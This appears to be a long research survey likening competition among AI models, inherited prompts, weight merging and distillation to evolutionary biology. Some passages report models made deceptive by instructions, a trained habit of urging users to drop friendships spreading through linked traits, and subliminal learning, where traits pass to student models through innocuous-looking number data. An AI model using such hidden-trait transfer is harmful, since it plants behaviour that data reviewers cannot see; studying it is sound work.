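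The equilibrium temperature rose with the number of players and stayed at or below the socially best one, as the theory predicts. Llama 3.1 was the best model for a single player, but Phi-3.5 earned more when there were many. At temperature zero, 92 percent of Llama's answers were valid, compared with 68 percent of Phi-3.5's. At high temperatures, much of the extra variety in Llama's answers came from invalid ones, while Phi-3.5 produced many different valid answers. When players could choose between these two models, a lone player chose Llama and most players in larger games chose Phi-3.5. In every pairing of the six models, some players chose each model once the game was large enough.

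The second experiment used four image generators to design app icons. Each generator made 25 images from the text description of each of 30 real icons. In the simulated game, producers chose a generator, and the producer whose image was closest to the real icon won the customer. CogView4's images were closest on average, at a distance of 0.413 on a scale meant to match human perception, followed by FLUX.1-dev at 0.428, Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 0.442 and PixArt-Sigma at 0.462.

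Despite CogView4's lead, producers spread more evenly across the generators as their number rose towards 20, and the images became more varied. However, the result for CogView4 depended on how Raghavan measured distance. On a second scale, FLUX.1-dev was the best generator and no producer chose CogView4 at equilibrium.

Both experiments used real outputs but calculated the producers' choices instead of observing them. They show that these tools differ enough for producers to gain by diversifying, but not that real producers would notice the gain and act on it.

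### How the model differs from competition among birds

In biological terms, the value of an output corresponds to the carrying capacity K(x), and the crowding rule to the competition function. Competition in Scattergories is extremely narrow, because "salmon" competes at full strength with another "salmon" and not at all with "snapper". In the bird model, the narrower competition is, the more closely the final spread of bill sizes matches the food supply. Similarly, in Raghavan's model with equal sharing and many producers, the share of producers making each output approaches that output's share of the total value, which is 60 and 40 percent in the example.

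But Scattergories answers have no natural order, so no answer is intermediate between "salmon" and "snapper", and there are no widths σC and σK to compare. The icon game is closer to the bird model because similar images compete more strongly than different ones. Raghavan did not estimate how quickly that competition weakens as images become less similar.

Choice also removes the obstacles that slow a split among birds, because a producer can change outputs overnight, without waiting for a mutation or passing through less profitable intermediates. But it leaves no reason for distinct types to form. Suppose a large population of producers meet in random pairs and choose between outputs worth 3 and 2. If 80 percent always make the first output and 20 percent always make the second, everyone earns 1.80 on average. They earn the same if every producer instead makes the first output 80 percent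 of the time. Sasaki and Okada found the same ambiguity in players who inherit a probability of contributing. Varied outputs are therefore not evidence that producers, or the tools they use, have split into types.

Tools resemble lineages more than producers do, because developers often build new versions from old ones. A tool that served a neglected part of the market could keep its users and have successors. Raghavan suggests that developers might aim for such a niche, but the model does not include the development of new tools.

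### How similar AI outputs are

Current AI models show surprisingly little of the variety that competition might encourage. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each language model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the responses using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

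These scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues compared them with randomly paired responses, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, with pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but less than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

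*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured similarity without embeddings by asking 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95 percent of those for tools. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues had pointed out that similarity means little without a human baseline. Parikh provides one for 20 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them.

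Models differ more in how they write than in what they say. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and form. On a standard embedding measure, the average distance was 0.10 between two responses from the same model, 0.18 between responses from different models, and 0.90 between random pairs of responses. For how a response opens, the same three distances were 0.07, 0.32 and 0.36, so openings from different models differed almost as much as those from random pairs.

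### Whether the findings conflict

Most of this evidence is compatible with Raghavan's model, because none of these tests rewarded a rare answer. Parikh's census is close to Scattergories without the competition, since a model that answers "oak" when asked for a tree isn't penalized if 104 others give the same answer. The census therefore shows how models answer when there is no penalty for matching others, while Raghavan's experiments concern how producers would use models when there is one.

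In Parikh's results, models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the next one, which limits how much producers could gain by switching tools. For example, "mustard" made up 91 percent of the condiments other than "ketchup". A producer gains nothing by switching between two tools that rank their outputs in the same order. Raghavan found substantial differences in ranking among the six small models, but those games included less obvious requests, such as kinds of soup beginning with Z. Models may well agree on common answers and differ on rarer ones.

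Some models also give answers that the others rarely give. Parikh scored each model by how unlikely its answers were among those of all the other models, with each extra point meaning half as likely. Most major assistants scored between 1 and 2. Phi-4 scored highest, at 5.30. It is from the same family as Phi-3.5, which did well in crowded games. Of Phi-4's answers, 32 percent were unique to it. In a sample of 22 of these unique answers, 15 were valid, so part of its variety would be useful in Scattergories.

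Findings conflict over whether competing AI models remain similar. Raghavan concludes that homogenization is unlikely to persist in competitive markets, and AI developers have been competing intensely for years. Qiu and colleagues compared models released from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. The growing differences were in matters such as wording and detailed content, while the overall meaning of responses became more alike. Parikh found no general trend after allowing for the size and price tier of models. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist with successive releases, while the newest generation of Claude models became less so.

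One possible reason is that giving many users similar answers hurts the users more than the developer. An agency with an unoriginal slogan may lose a client, but the developer has already sold the service. Developers would have a reason to make their models' content more distinctive if enough users switched tools to avoid sounding like their rivals. No study here measured how often users switch for this reason.

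### Plasticity instead of a split

Even where crowding puts similar tools at a disadvantage, one model might provide all the variety that the market rewards. Rueffler and colleagues stress that plasticity can relieve disruptive selection without any increase in inherited variation. Aquatic buttercups, for example, grow one kind of leaf under water and another above it. Rueffler and colleagues expect plasticity where organisms have reliable cues about their surroundings, where being plastic carries little disadvantage, and where high gene flow prevents local types from forming. It is also likely when conditions alternate predictably over time.

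Learning can have a similar effect. Individual finches on Cocos Island specialise in different foods regardless of age, sex or body shape, possibly because they learn by watching other birds. Rueffler and colleagues argue that whichever kind of variation is available first may reduce disruptive selection before other responses begin. A population that can already learn new behaviour may therefore never split.

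A language model that changes its behaviour with its prompt is also a plastic type, with the prompt as the cue and the weights unchanged. Rewriting a prompt is usually much quicker and cheaper than training another model, so plasticity has the head start that Rueffler and colleagues describe. How much variety plasticity can supply depends on how far a prompt can shift a model from its usual behaviour.

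Raghavan compared variation within and between tools by having each of the six language models play Scattergories with 11 prompts at three temperatures, which gave 33 versions of each model. Some prompts asked for creative answers that nobody else would think of. To compare two versions, Raghavan calculated how much probability would have to move for their answers to have the same ranking. Suppose one version answers "salmon" 50 percent of the time, "snapper" 30 percent and "swordfish" 20 percent, while another gives them 45, 20 and 35 percent. Moving 7.5 percentage points from "swordfish" to "snapper" in the second version would be enough to match the first one's ranking.

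In this game, switching models changed the rankings much more than rewording the prompt did. A standard clustering program, told only to find six groups, correctly grouped every version of the six models. Raghavan then added three prompts designed to produce unusual answers. One of them moved the rankings further from those of the default prompt, but the program still grouped every version correctly.

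Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar limit in newer, larger models. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain prompt and five that encouraged originality. The two most effective prompts reduced the share of the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses that could be classified. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, and this change could be due to chance. This is roughly what Raghavan's assumption predicts, since the prompts evened out the probabilities more than they added new ideas. But the evidence is weak, because about twice as many responses fitted no single idea under the new prompts.

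All these prompts asked only for more variety within the same task. Plasticity is greater when a prompt changes the task or the aim. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, instructions alone made copies of one model more cooperative or more deceptive. Such goals are easy to specify in words, so one model could probably serve several of them, even if it would struggle to produce a very unusual metaphor.

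Different prompts count as plasticity only if the next generation doesn't inherit them. If the firm copies "be patient" into the standing instructions of new agents, the agents could split into patient and pushy lineages even though they all run on the same weights.

Plasticity prevents such a split only if the flexible type performs almost as well as the specialists. The *E. coli* that fed on glucose and acetate split despite their plasticity, apparently because flexibility reduced their fitness. A flexible sales agent might cost the firm more to run, because it has to process longer instructions or needs a larger model to follow them. The agent would also need a reliable cue. If customers reveal at the start whether they want a quick deal or a long relationship, one kind of agent can serve both, but an agent that finds out only after it has pushed too hard has already lost the sale.

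## Language-model agents selected in simulated markets

Pilgrim and colleagues tested how inherited prompts evolve in two small markets that paid for different things. Agents became careful and slow in one market, and quick but usually wrong in the other. But neither market had a rule that could keep two types of agent coexisting within it.

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In every round they all received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced it, using a prompt that Claude had rewritten from that of one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Claude was told to vary the prompt freely.

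There were ten runs in each of three conditions:

- In the accuracy market, an agent lost 500 units for a wrong answer. It broke even if 80 percent of its answers were right.
- In the token market, an agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote (a token is a word or part of a word), and errors cost nothing. It broke even at 100 tokens per answer.
- In the neutral condition there was no money. Two random agents disappeared each round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them.

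The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. They therefore could not adapt on purpose.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
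| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they suggest that Claude's rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. Token use in the accuracy market ended only slightly above the neutral level, so its rise could have the same cause. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the other three changes in the two markets to selection.

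A founding lineage is one of the 20 original agents and all its descendants, so several lineages can behave alike. The accuracy market ended with 5.1 lineages, close to the neutral condition's 6.7, but it replaced far fewer agents. Removing and copying agents at random at that slower pace would have left about ten lineages, so the 5.1 reflects strong selection.

### Why the markets diverged but had no reason to split

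The two markets diverged because no prompt ever passed from one to the other. Every run of the token market ended with lower accuracy and lower token use than any run of the accuracy market.

Within a market, an agent's earnings did not depend on what the others did. An agent that wrote 90 tokens gained 10 units a round whether it was the only thrifty agent or one of 20. Its chance of being copied did depend on the others, because only the five most profitable agents could be parents. But thrifty agents earn the most in the token market however common they are, so ranking agents by profit does not help a rare type that earns less. As with the birds that have fixed numbers of offspring, one type eventually replaces the other.

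Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up market that prices both accuracy and tokens. That change alone would not preserve both kinds of agent. With the same fines and charges, the average agent from the end of the accuracy market would lose 373 units a round, and the average agent from the end of the token market would lose 510. Different prices could reverse the order, but the type with the better balance would still take over.

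In the Minority Game, players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win, so each player's score depends on what the others choose. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents play the game repeatedly, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained 1 point and losers lost 1.

| Agents running Pro | Average lead of Pro over Flash-Lite, per round |
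|---|---|
| 1 of 11 | +0.11 |
| 2 of 11 | −0.02 |
| 3 of 11 | −0.04 |
| 6 of 11 | −0.33 |

Pro earned more than the other model when it was rare and less when it was common, as coexistence requires. The likely reason is that copies of Pro tended to choose the same side, and six agents that lean the same way usually form the majority. However, Chong and colleagues had only two or three runs for each mixture, and the standard error for the lone Pro agent was 0.13, larger than its lead. The agents also did not reproduce, so the experiment could not show whether the shares would settle. The two models' earnings were equal somewhere between one and two Pro agents out of 11, and in a group that small, chance would soon remove Pro.

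### Traits that move together

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, which did not penalize errors but charged for every step an agent wrote out. Claude's separate thinking mode was off, so an agent could work through a problem only by writing out the steps. Prompts such as "Silence is mandatory" spread in this market, while prompts in the accuracy market came to include "Double-check your calculations".

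Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create the link. Biologists call these correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. Accuracy was low at the end of all ten runs of the token market. Hitchhiking would have raised accuracy in some runs and lowered it in others, so it does not explain the collapse.

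Selection can still weaken the correlation between two traits if it rewards both. *CROP* (Shah, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) used language models to improve prompts for both accuracy and brevity. On school-level maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 198 tokens and 95.3 percent accuracy when told to think step by step. With the improved prompt, it used 50 tokens and reached 93.4 percent. When told to give no reasoning, it used 9 tokens and accuracy fell to 51 percent. The model needed some reasoning, but much of what it wrote when thinking step by step was unnecessary. The five-digit multiplications in the token market probably involved less unnecessary reasoning.

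Other links between traits have no such practical basis. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. The documents alone did not make the models show either habit noticeably. But after further training only to explain science like a rubber duck, the models also began urging users to let friendships fade. Across three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23 to 93 percent of test answers. It appeared in at most 10 percent after training on a similar habit that the documents had not mentioned, such as explaining science like a teacher.

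A prompt that asked for the first habit also brought out the second in 45 to 56 percent of answers. If agents inherit prompts, a market that favoured the first habit could therefore spread the second without anyone rewarding it or writing it into a prompt. The links can also form chains. When one set of documents paired habits A and B and another paired B and C, training on A brought out C as well.

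Researchers need good controls to establish such a link. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models became less accurate after training on conversations rewritten in a warm tone, but not after training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, also trained models on the original conversations. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a truthfulness test fell from 0.74 to 0.65 after training on either the warm or the original version. Its maths score fell from 0.39 to 0.25 with the original version and rose slightly with the warm one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the training data caused most of the decline. They used about ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, and their models were smaller than those in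 its cold-tone test, so both results could be correct.

If a population branched on one trait, correlated traits, like hitchhiking, could also leave its two types with different goals.

### Learners that specialise by winning

Identical learners did become specialists in an experiment by Li (2026), *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, which used eight small forecasting programs instead of language models. The programs made predictions from data on cryptocurrency, commodities, weather, sunlight, traffic or air pollution. Li sorted each kind of data into four or six conditions, such as rising, falling, sideways and volatile markets.

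In each round, every learner picks one of five forecasting methods, and only the most successful learner updates. It becomes more likely to use the same method again in that round's conditions, and its affinity for those conditions rises. Li's specialisation index is 0 if a learner's affinities are spread evenly over the conditions and 1 if they are concentrated on one. After 500 rounds the index averaged 0.75, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random.

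The rules account for much of this. The index reached 0.75 with a bonus of up to 30 percent for learners competing in their preferred conditions, which directly rewards specialising. Without the bonus, it was only 0.33. Li argues that competition alone is still enough to produce specialisation, because 0.33 is well above 0.13.

But without the bonus, affinity has no effect on what a learner does. It is only a record of where the learner has won, and random wins can make that record uneven. In the worked example in Li's appendix, a win raises one affinity and lowers each of the others by a fixed amount. If the conditions were equally common and the winners random, this rule would not pull the affinities back towards an even spread. The average index would reach roughly 0.13 after about ten wins, and a learner that wins one round in eight wins about 60 times in 500 rounds. The main text gives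 a slightly different rule that does pull affinities back, so it is unclear how much of the 0.33 is due to chance.

The index also scores each learner separately, so eight learners that all preferred rising markets would score as highly as eight that had divided the conditions among themselves. Each learner keeps a separate record of what works in each set of conditions, so it faces no trade-off between doing well in rising markets and doing well in falling ones. A generalist is slow to emerge mainly because learners that lose a round learn nothing from it, and Li expects that letting several learners update in each round would weaken specialisation.

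Populations of specialists predicted 26.5 percent better than populations in which every learner always used the single best method. A single learner that switched methods as conditions changed might do just as well, and Li acknowledges that the paper lacks this comparison.

Part of the result is relevant to splitting because it shows that rare expertise is an advantage, which it was not in the accuracy and token markets. A learner that is the only expert in its conditions wins most of the rounds played under them, while one of four equal experts wins about a quarter. But Li's learners have no offspring, so a population of them cannot branch in the evolutionary sense.

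### An experiment that would test branching

No published experiment appears to combine inherited prompts with pay that falls as similar agents become common. A test would need a single market, a graded trait and a rule that splits payments among similar agents.

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, evolved programs that recognise handwritten digits. Each example was worth a fixed amount, which the programs divided in proportion to their scores on it. Populations without this rule lost their variety early and settled on worse solutions.

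The same rule could govern the imaginary sales agents. Suppose customers' preferences range from a quick deal to a long relationship and form a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. Each agent's instructions give it a position on the same scale, and it serves a customer at distance *d* with quality exp(−d²/2w²), where *w* is the agent's reach. Each customer pays a fixed fee, which the agents divide in proportion to how well they served that customer.

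The population would evolve towards the middle from either side. Once all the agents were there, a rare agent at position *y* would earn this multiple of what each of the others earned:

exp[(y²/2w²) · (s²/w² − 1)]

The multiple is above 1 if *w* is smaller than *s*. The middle is then a branching point, as it is for birds when σC is smaller than σK. If customers instead paid every agent separately for the quality of its service, the multiple would be exp(−y²/2(s² + w²)). That is always below 1, so the population would stay in the middle. The table gives the rare agent's earnings relative to the others' for s = 1 and y = 0.3.

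| Reach of each agent | Agents share the fee | Customers pay each agent separately |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, w = 0.5 | 72% more | 4% less |
| Wide, w = 1.5 | 1% less | 1% less |

Only one of the four markets should split, so running all four would test the theory, not just the effect of competition. Abrantes and colleagues also varied the strength of sharing by raising the divisor, the total score, to a power α, where 0 means no sharing and 1 means full sharing. In the sales market, the middle would be a branching point only if *w* were below √α · *s*. An experimenter could increase α gradually and see whether the split began at the predicted value.

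The split might not last, because two bell curves again allow the agents to end up spread smoothly. Limiting the agents' positions to between −0.5 and +0.5 would help keep the two groups apart. With s = 1 and w = 0.5, a middle agent facing equal groups at the two limits would earn about 16 percent less than the agents in those groups.

A new prompt may also not inherit behaviour in the proportion requested. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, measured how well new prompts for negotiating agents picked up behaviour from a second agent, the donor. They scored behaviour from 0 (like the original agent) to 1 (like the donor). When a model rewrote the original prompt freely, asking for 30 percent of the donor's behaviour moved the score by only 0.10. Adding short rules drawn from the donor's replies moved it by 0.33. Free rewriting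 also shifted behaviour by about 0.30 even when none of the donor's behaviour was requested.

Free rewriting clearly passed on enough of the parent's traits for selection to work in the token market. But in a test of branching, its large accidental shifts could keep producing intermediate agents and hide a split. It would be safer to copy the parent's prompt exactly except for a small change to one instruction. Experimenters should then measure each agent's position from its behaviour in a fixed set of situations, not from the wording of its prompt.

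The runs would need to be much larger or longer than those of Pilgrim and colleagues. If two equally successful types start at equal shares in a population of 20, one will disappear by chance after about 280 replacements on average. A run of the token market had only about 50 replacements, so finding two types at the end would prove little. A few hundred agents would also give a rare type a better chance of becoming established.

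Differences in behaviour between groups of agents would not be enough to show that a population had split. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types among 154 agents that competed for a limited resource. But they had assigned the agents different personalities, such as "optimist" and "contrarian", and no agent inherited anything from another. In the sales market, all the agents should start with the same prompt, and records of descent should show whether two groups came from a common ancestor.

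If two groups appeared, the experimenters would turn off mutation of the prompts, because mutation alone can keep two types present, as it may have done in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. They would then introduce each group at about 5 percent of a population of the other, and each should increase. Agents from the middle of the scale should decline when introduced into a mixture of both groups. If the sales market were as noisy as the Minority Game, reducing the standard error from 0.13 with three runs to 0.04 would take about 30 runs.

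The experimenters should also run the market with and without first messages that reveal what a customer wants. The comparison would show whether plasticity kept a population from splitting.

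## Merging, distillation and shared ancestry among AI models

In the proposed sales market, each new agent copies its instructions from a single parent, so nothing mixes the two groups once they have formed. In practice, developers do mix AI models by merging their weights or distilling one into another.

How long a split among AI models would last depends partly on which of three biological patterns of inheritance they follow. Clonal organisms copy the genes of one parent. Sexual organisms mix the genes of two similar parents in every generation, which can undo a split. Bacteria copy the genes of one parent but occasionally pick up a piece of DNA from another cell, sometimes one of a distant species.

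### Family trees of open models

Most open models inherit from a single parent, as clones do. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers can tag an uploaded model with the name of the model they started from, and the researchers used these tags to link children to parents. The longest lines of descent span nearly 40 generations.

To measure how alike two models were, the researchers compared their metadata (licence, language, task and so on), giving rare terms more weight. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and the resemblance weakened with distance in the family tree. But siblings were more alike than parent and child, which would not happen if models changed at random. If each child changed 10 of its parent's 100 traits at random, parent and child would share 90 traits and two siblings only about 81.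 So fine-tuned models must tend to differ from their parents in similar ways.

Licences changed in about 15 percent of parent-child pairs, mostly from restrictive ones, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Tasks changed in 23 percent of pairs. Child models had fewer listed languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long.

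All of this evidence concerns the models' labels rather than their behaviour. Fine-tuning software writes some of the labels, and about 30 percent of derived models have documentation marked as automatically generated. Sibling models made with the same software could therefore have similar labels but behave differently.

A merged model has at least two parents, so it joins branches that would stay separate in a tree. The researchers left merges out of their similarity analysis for this reason, and found them much rarer than other kinds of descent. They suggest that if merging spreads, nearly all the models could become linked in one huge family. The models would not necessarily have become alike, because a single merge can link two families of a thousand models each without changing any existing model.

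Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, built a family tree from models' behaviour instead. They gave 305 models the same 600 prompts and computed embeddings of the responses. They compressed each model's embeddings into a short list of numbers, its "DNA", and used a standard method from biology to group models with similar DNA. A classifier using this DNA correctly judged whether two models were related in more than 90 percent of test pairs, half of which were related.

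The tree grouped known relatives together and roughly followed the order in which the model families were released. Fine-tuning a Llama model on up to 10,000 maths problems changed its DNA but left most of the pattern in place. However, the grouping method always produces a tree, even if some of the models are merges, and similarity alone cannot show which of two models is the parent.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, developed a way to infer which of two related models is the parent and which was fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and its descendants keep much of that increase. If one model fits the examples from tasks A and B and another fits only those from A, the first is therefore more likely to be the child than the parent. When the researchers had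 the original training examples, their method identified the right parent for 74 percent of models, in small trees where a random guess would be right at most one time in six. They excluded merged models, which have no single parent.

### How merging works

Merging usually starts with several models that developers have fine-tuned from the same base model. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, describe the simplest method:

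1. Subtract the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model. The result, called a task vector, records what the training changed.
2. Average the task vectors.
3. Add the average to the base model's weights.

With base weights θ0 and task vectors τ1 to τn, the merged weights are

θ0 + (τ1 + τ2 + … + τn)/n

Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in model A and 0.8 in model B. The changes are +0.4 and −0.2, which average +0.1, so the merged weight is 1.1. If B's training had left the weight at 1.0, the merged weight would be 1.2, which keeps half of A's change.

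Gilestro compares this dilution to blending inheritance, the idea, common before Mendel, that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that blending would halve a rare useful trait at every cross, until selection could no longer preserve it. This problem doesn't arise with genes, because a parent passes on each one whole or not at all, but it does arise when model weights are averaged.

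Merging can still produce a model that is better than its parents. Gilestro fine-tuned three copies of a small language model, each on a different kind of task. The best specialist answered 59 percent of the questions correctly, a merge of the three answered 65 percent, and only merged models were competent at every kind of task. On harder tasks, with a larger model, merging by simple averaging did no better than the best specialist, at 41 percent. Routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the right one, reached 50 percent.

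Merging more models at once often hurts performance. Cao and colleagues merged each of 25 random groups of eight fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. In two thirds of the groups, the merged model scored more than 30 percent lower on at least one task than the version fine-tuned for that task. Only one group stayed within 10 percent on every task. Losses also varied widely between tasks. When they averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the score fell from 96 to 94.5 percent on a test of sentiment and from 79 to 20 percent on a test of what pronouns refer to.

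Cao and colleagues conclude that the combination of tasks matters much more than the merging method, although one of their five methods did far worse than the others on several models. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the method, because two models that merge well with one method may fail with a different one.

The distance between the parents' weights is a poor guide to whether a merge will work. Cao and colleagues found that differences in how the parents internally represented the same inputs predicted failure well, while measures of conflict between their weight changes hardly predicted it. *Will it Merge?* (2026) instead links merging success to the common ancestor, reporting that fine-tuned models merge best when the base model already contained some knowledge relevant to their tasks.

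Models with different architectures can't be merged by simply averaging their weights, because the weights don't correspond. Developers can get around this with extra work. *Transport and Merge* (2026) describes a method that feeds both models the same small set of inputs and matches neurons that respond in similar ways. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) transfers adapters, which are small sets of added weights, between Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, though this still requires some training examples.

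### Merged models and hybrids

A failed merge resembles a biological hybrid that is sterile or dies young. When two populations live apart, each collects mutations that work well with its own genes, but natural selection never acts on the combinations that a hybrid would inherit. Some of those combinations, called Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibilities, are harmful. *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes* (2022) cites an estimate that more than 100 regions of the genome kill hybrids between two species of fruit fly.

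In the gene network simulations in *A Boolean Gene Regulatory Model of heterosis and speciation* (2013), hybrids between two separated populations at first did better than their parents, but their fitness later collapsed suddenly, usually in fewer than ten generations.

Gilestro tested whether neural networks become incompatible in the same way, using small image classifiers copied from one trained network. Two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, which would ruin an average for a trivial reason, so Gilestro first lined up the matching units. The experiment then separated two possible causes of failure:

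- **Divergence without conflict.** Each network learned classes of image that the other lacked, for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training. Each forgot the other's classes and scored only about 50 percent on the full set. Their merge scored 95.5 percent, however long they had trained apart.
- **Conflict.** The two networks learned different labels for the same images. As the share of classes with conflicting labels grew, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97 to 3 percent.

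Language models gave similar results. Gilestro taught two specialist models opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as "sort this list" with no direction given. The merged model did worse than either parent on those requests. Specialists in unrelated tasks merged better after 12 rounds of training than after one.

This differs from biology, where Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibilities arise among changes that were harmless where they first occurred, and accumulate simply because populations are separated. Gilestro saw no such incompatibilities. Merges failed only when the parent models had learned contradictory answers to the same question, so no single model could have matched both. The failures that Cao and colleagues found might be a counterexample, since nobody designed those tasks to conflict, but the tasks' answer formats could have conflicted by accident.

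The comparison is also limited because a developer can make many merges of the same two parents in different proportions, test them all, delete the bad ones and still have the parents, whereas animals have to invest in each hybrid offspring and can't mate with an ancestor. In another of Gilestro's experiments, three lineages of language models learned new skills over six generations. Lineages that had to merge with one another in every generation peaked at 65 percent accuracy and then fell to 27 percent. Lineages that could refuse a bad merge ended at 79 percent, about the same as those that never merged. Lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier ended at 66 percent.

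Opposite goals probably count as conflict in this sense. A hard seller and a patient seller would respond differently to the same hesitant customer, so a merge of the two might not work at all. If it didn't, the firm would delete it and the two sellers would remain separate. If the goals differed only in degree, averaging might produce a competent agent with an intermediate goal, filling the gap between the two. Gilestro's experiments used labels and answer formats, so they do not show which outcome is more likely.

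### Distillation and hidden traits

Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so the student can have a completely different architecture. In this respect it resembles the transfer of a useful gene between distantly related bacteria. The student can also still behave much like other models in its own family. In Wu and colleagues' map of model behaviour, Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its own model lie close to other Qwen models.

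In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that student models can also acquire traits that never appear in the training text, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a language model that it loves cats, ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any response that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. In some cases, the copy names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

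Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other on any outputs also makes it more like the other in ways unrelated to those outputs. This would not be expected if the models started from different weights.

A shared base made the transfer much stronger in later experiments but wasn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers written by a teacher without the preference.

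| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the results in the last two rows are far above chance. But many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation might pass on less.

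Tang and colleagues also found that part of the hidden signal can be very simple. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often each number came first in its responses. In Pythia, these random numbers still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the preference.

Larger models also transmit traits more readily within a family than between families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, compared with only a few percent for a Llama student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a skill, counting letters, could be transmitted in the same way. In the most successful setup, training on text from a skilled teacher raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27 to 60 percent.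 A student from another family, Nemotron, did not improve, although it could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

One explanation is that a trait corresponds to a particular pattern of activity inside the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that parts of this pattern are specific to one model, so imitating the teacher's numbers recreates the pattern best in a closely related model.

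Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small adapter, while Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia even when training all the weights. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on context. At the best adapter size, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 9 percent.

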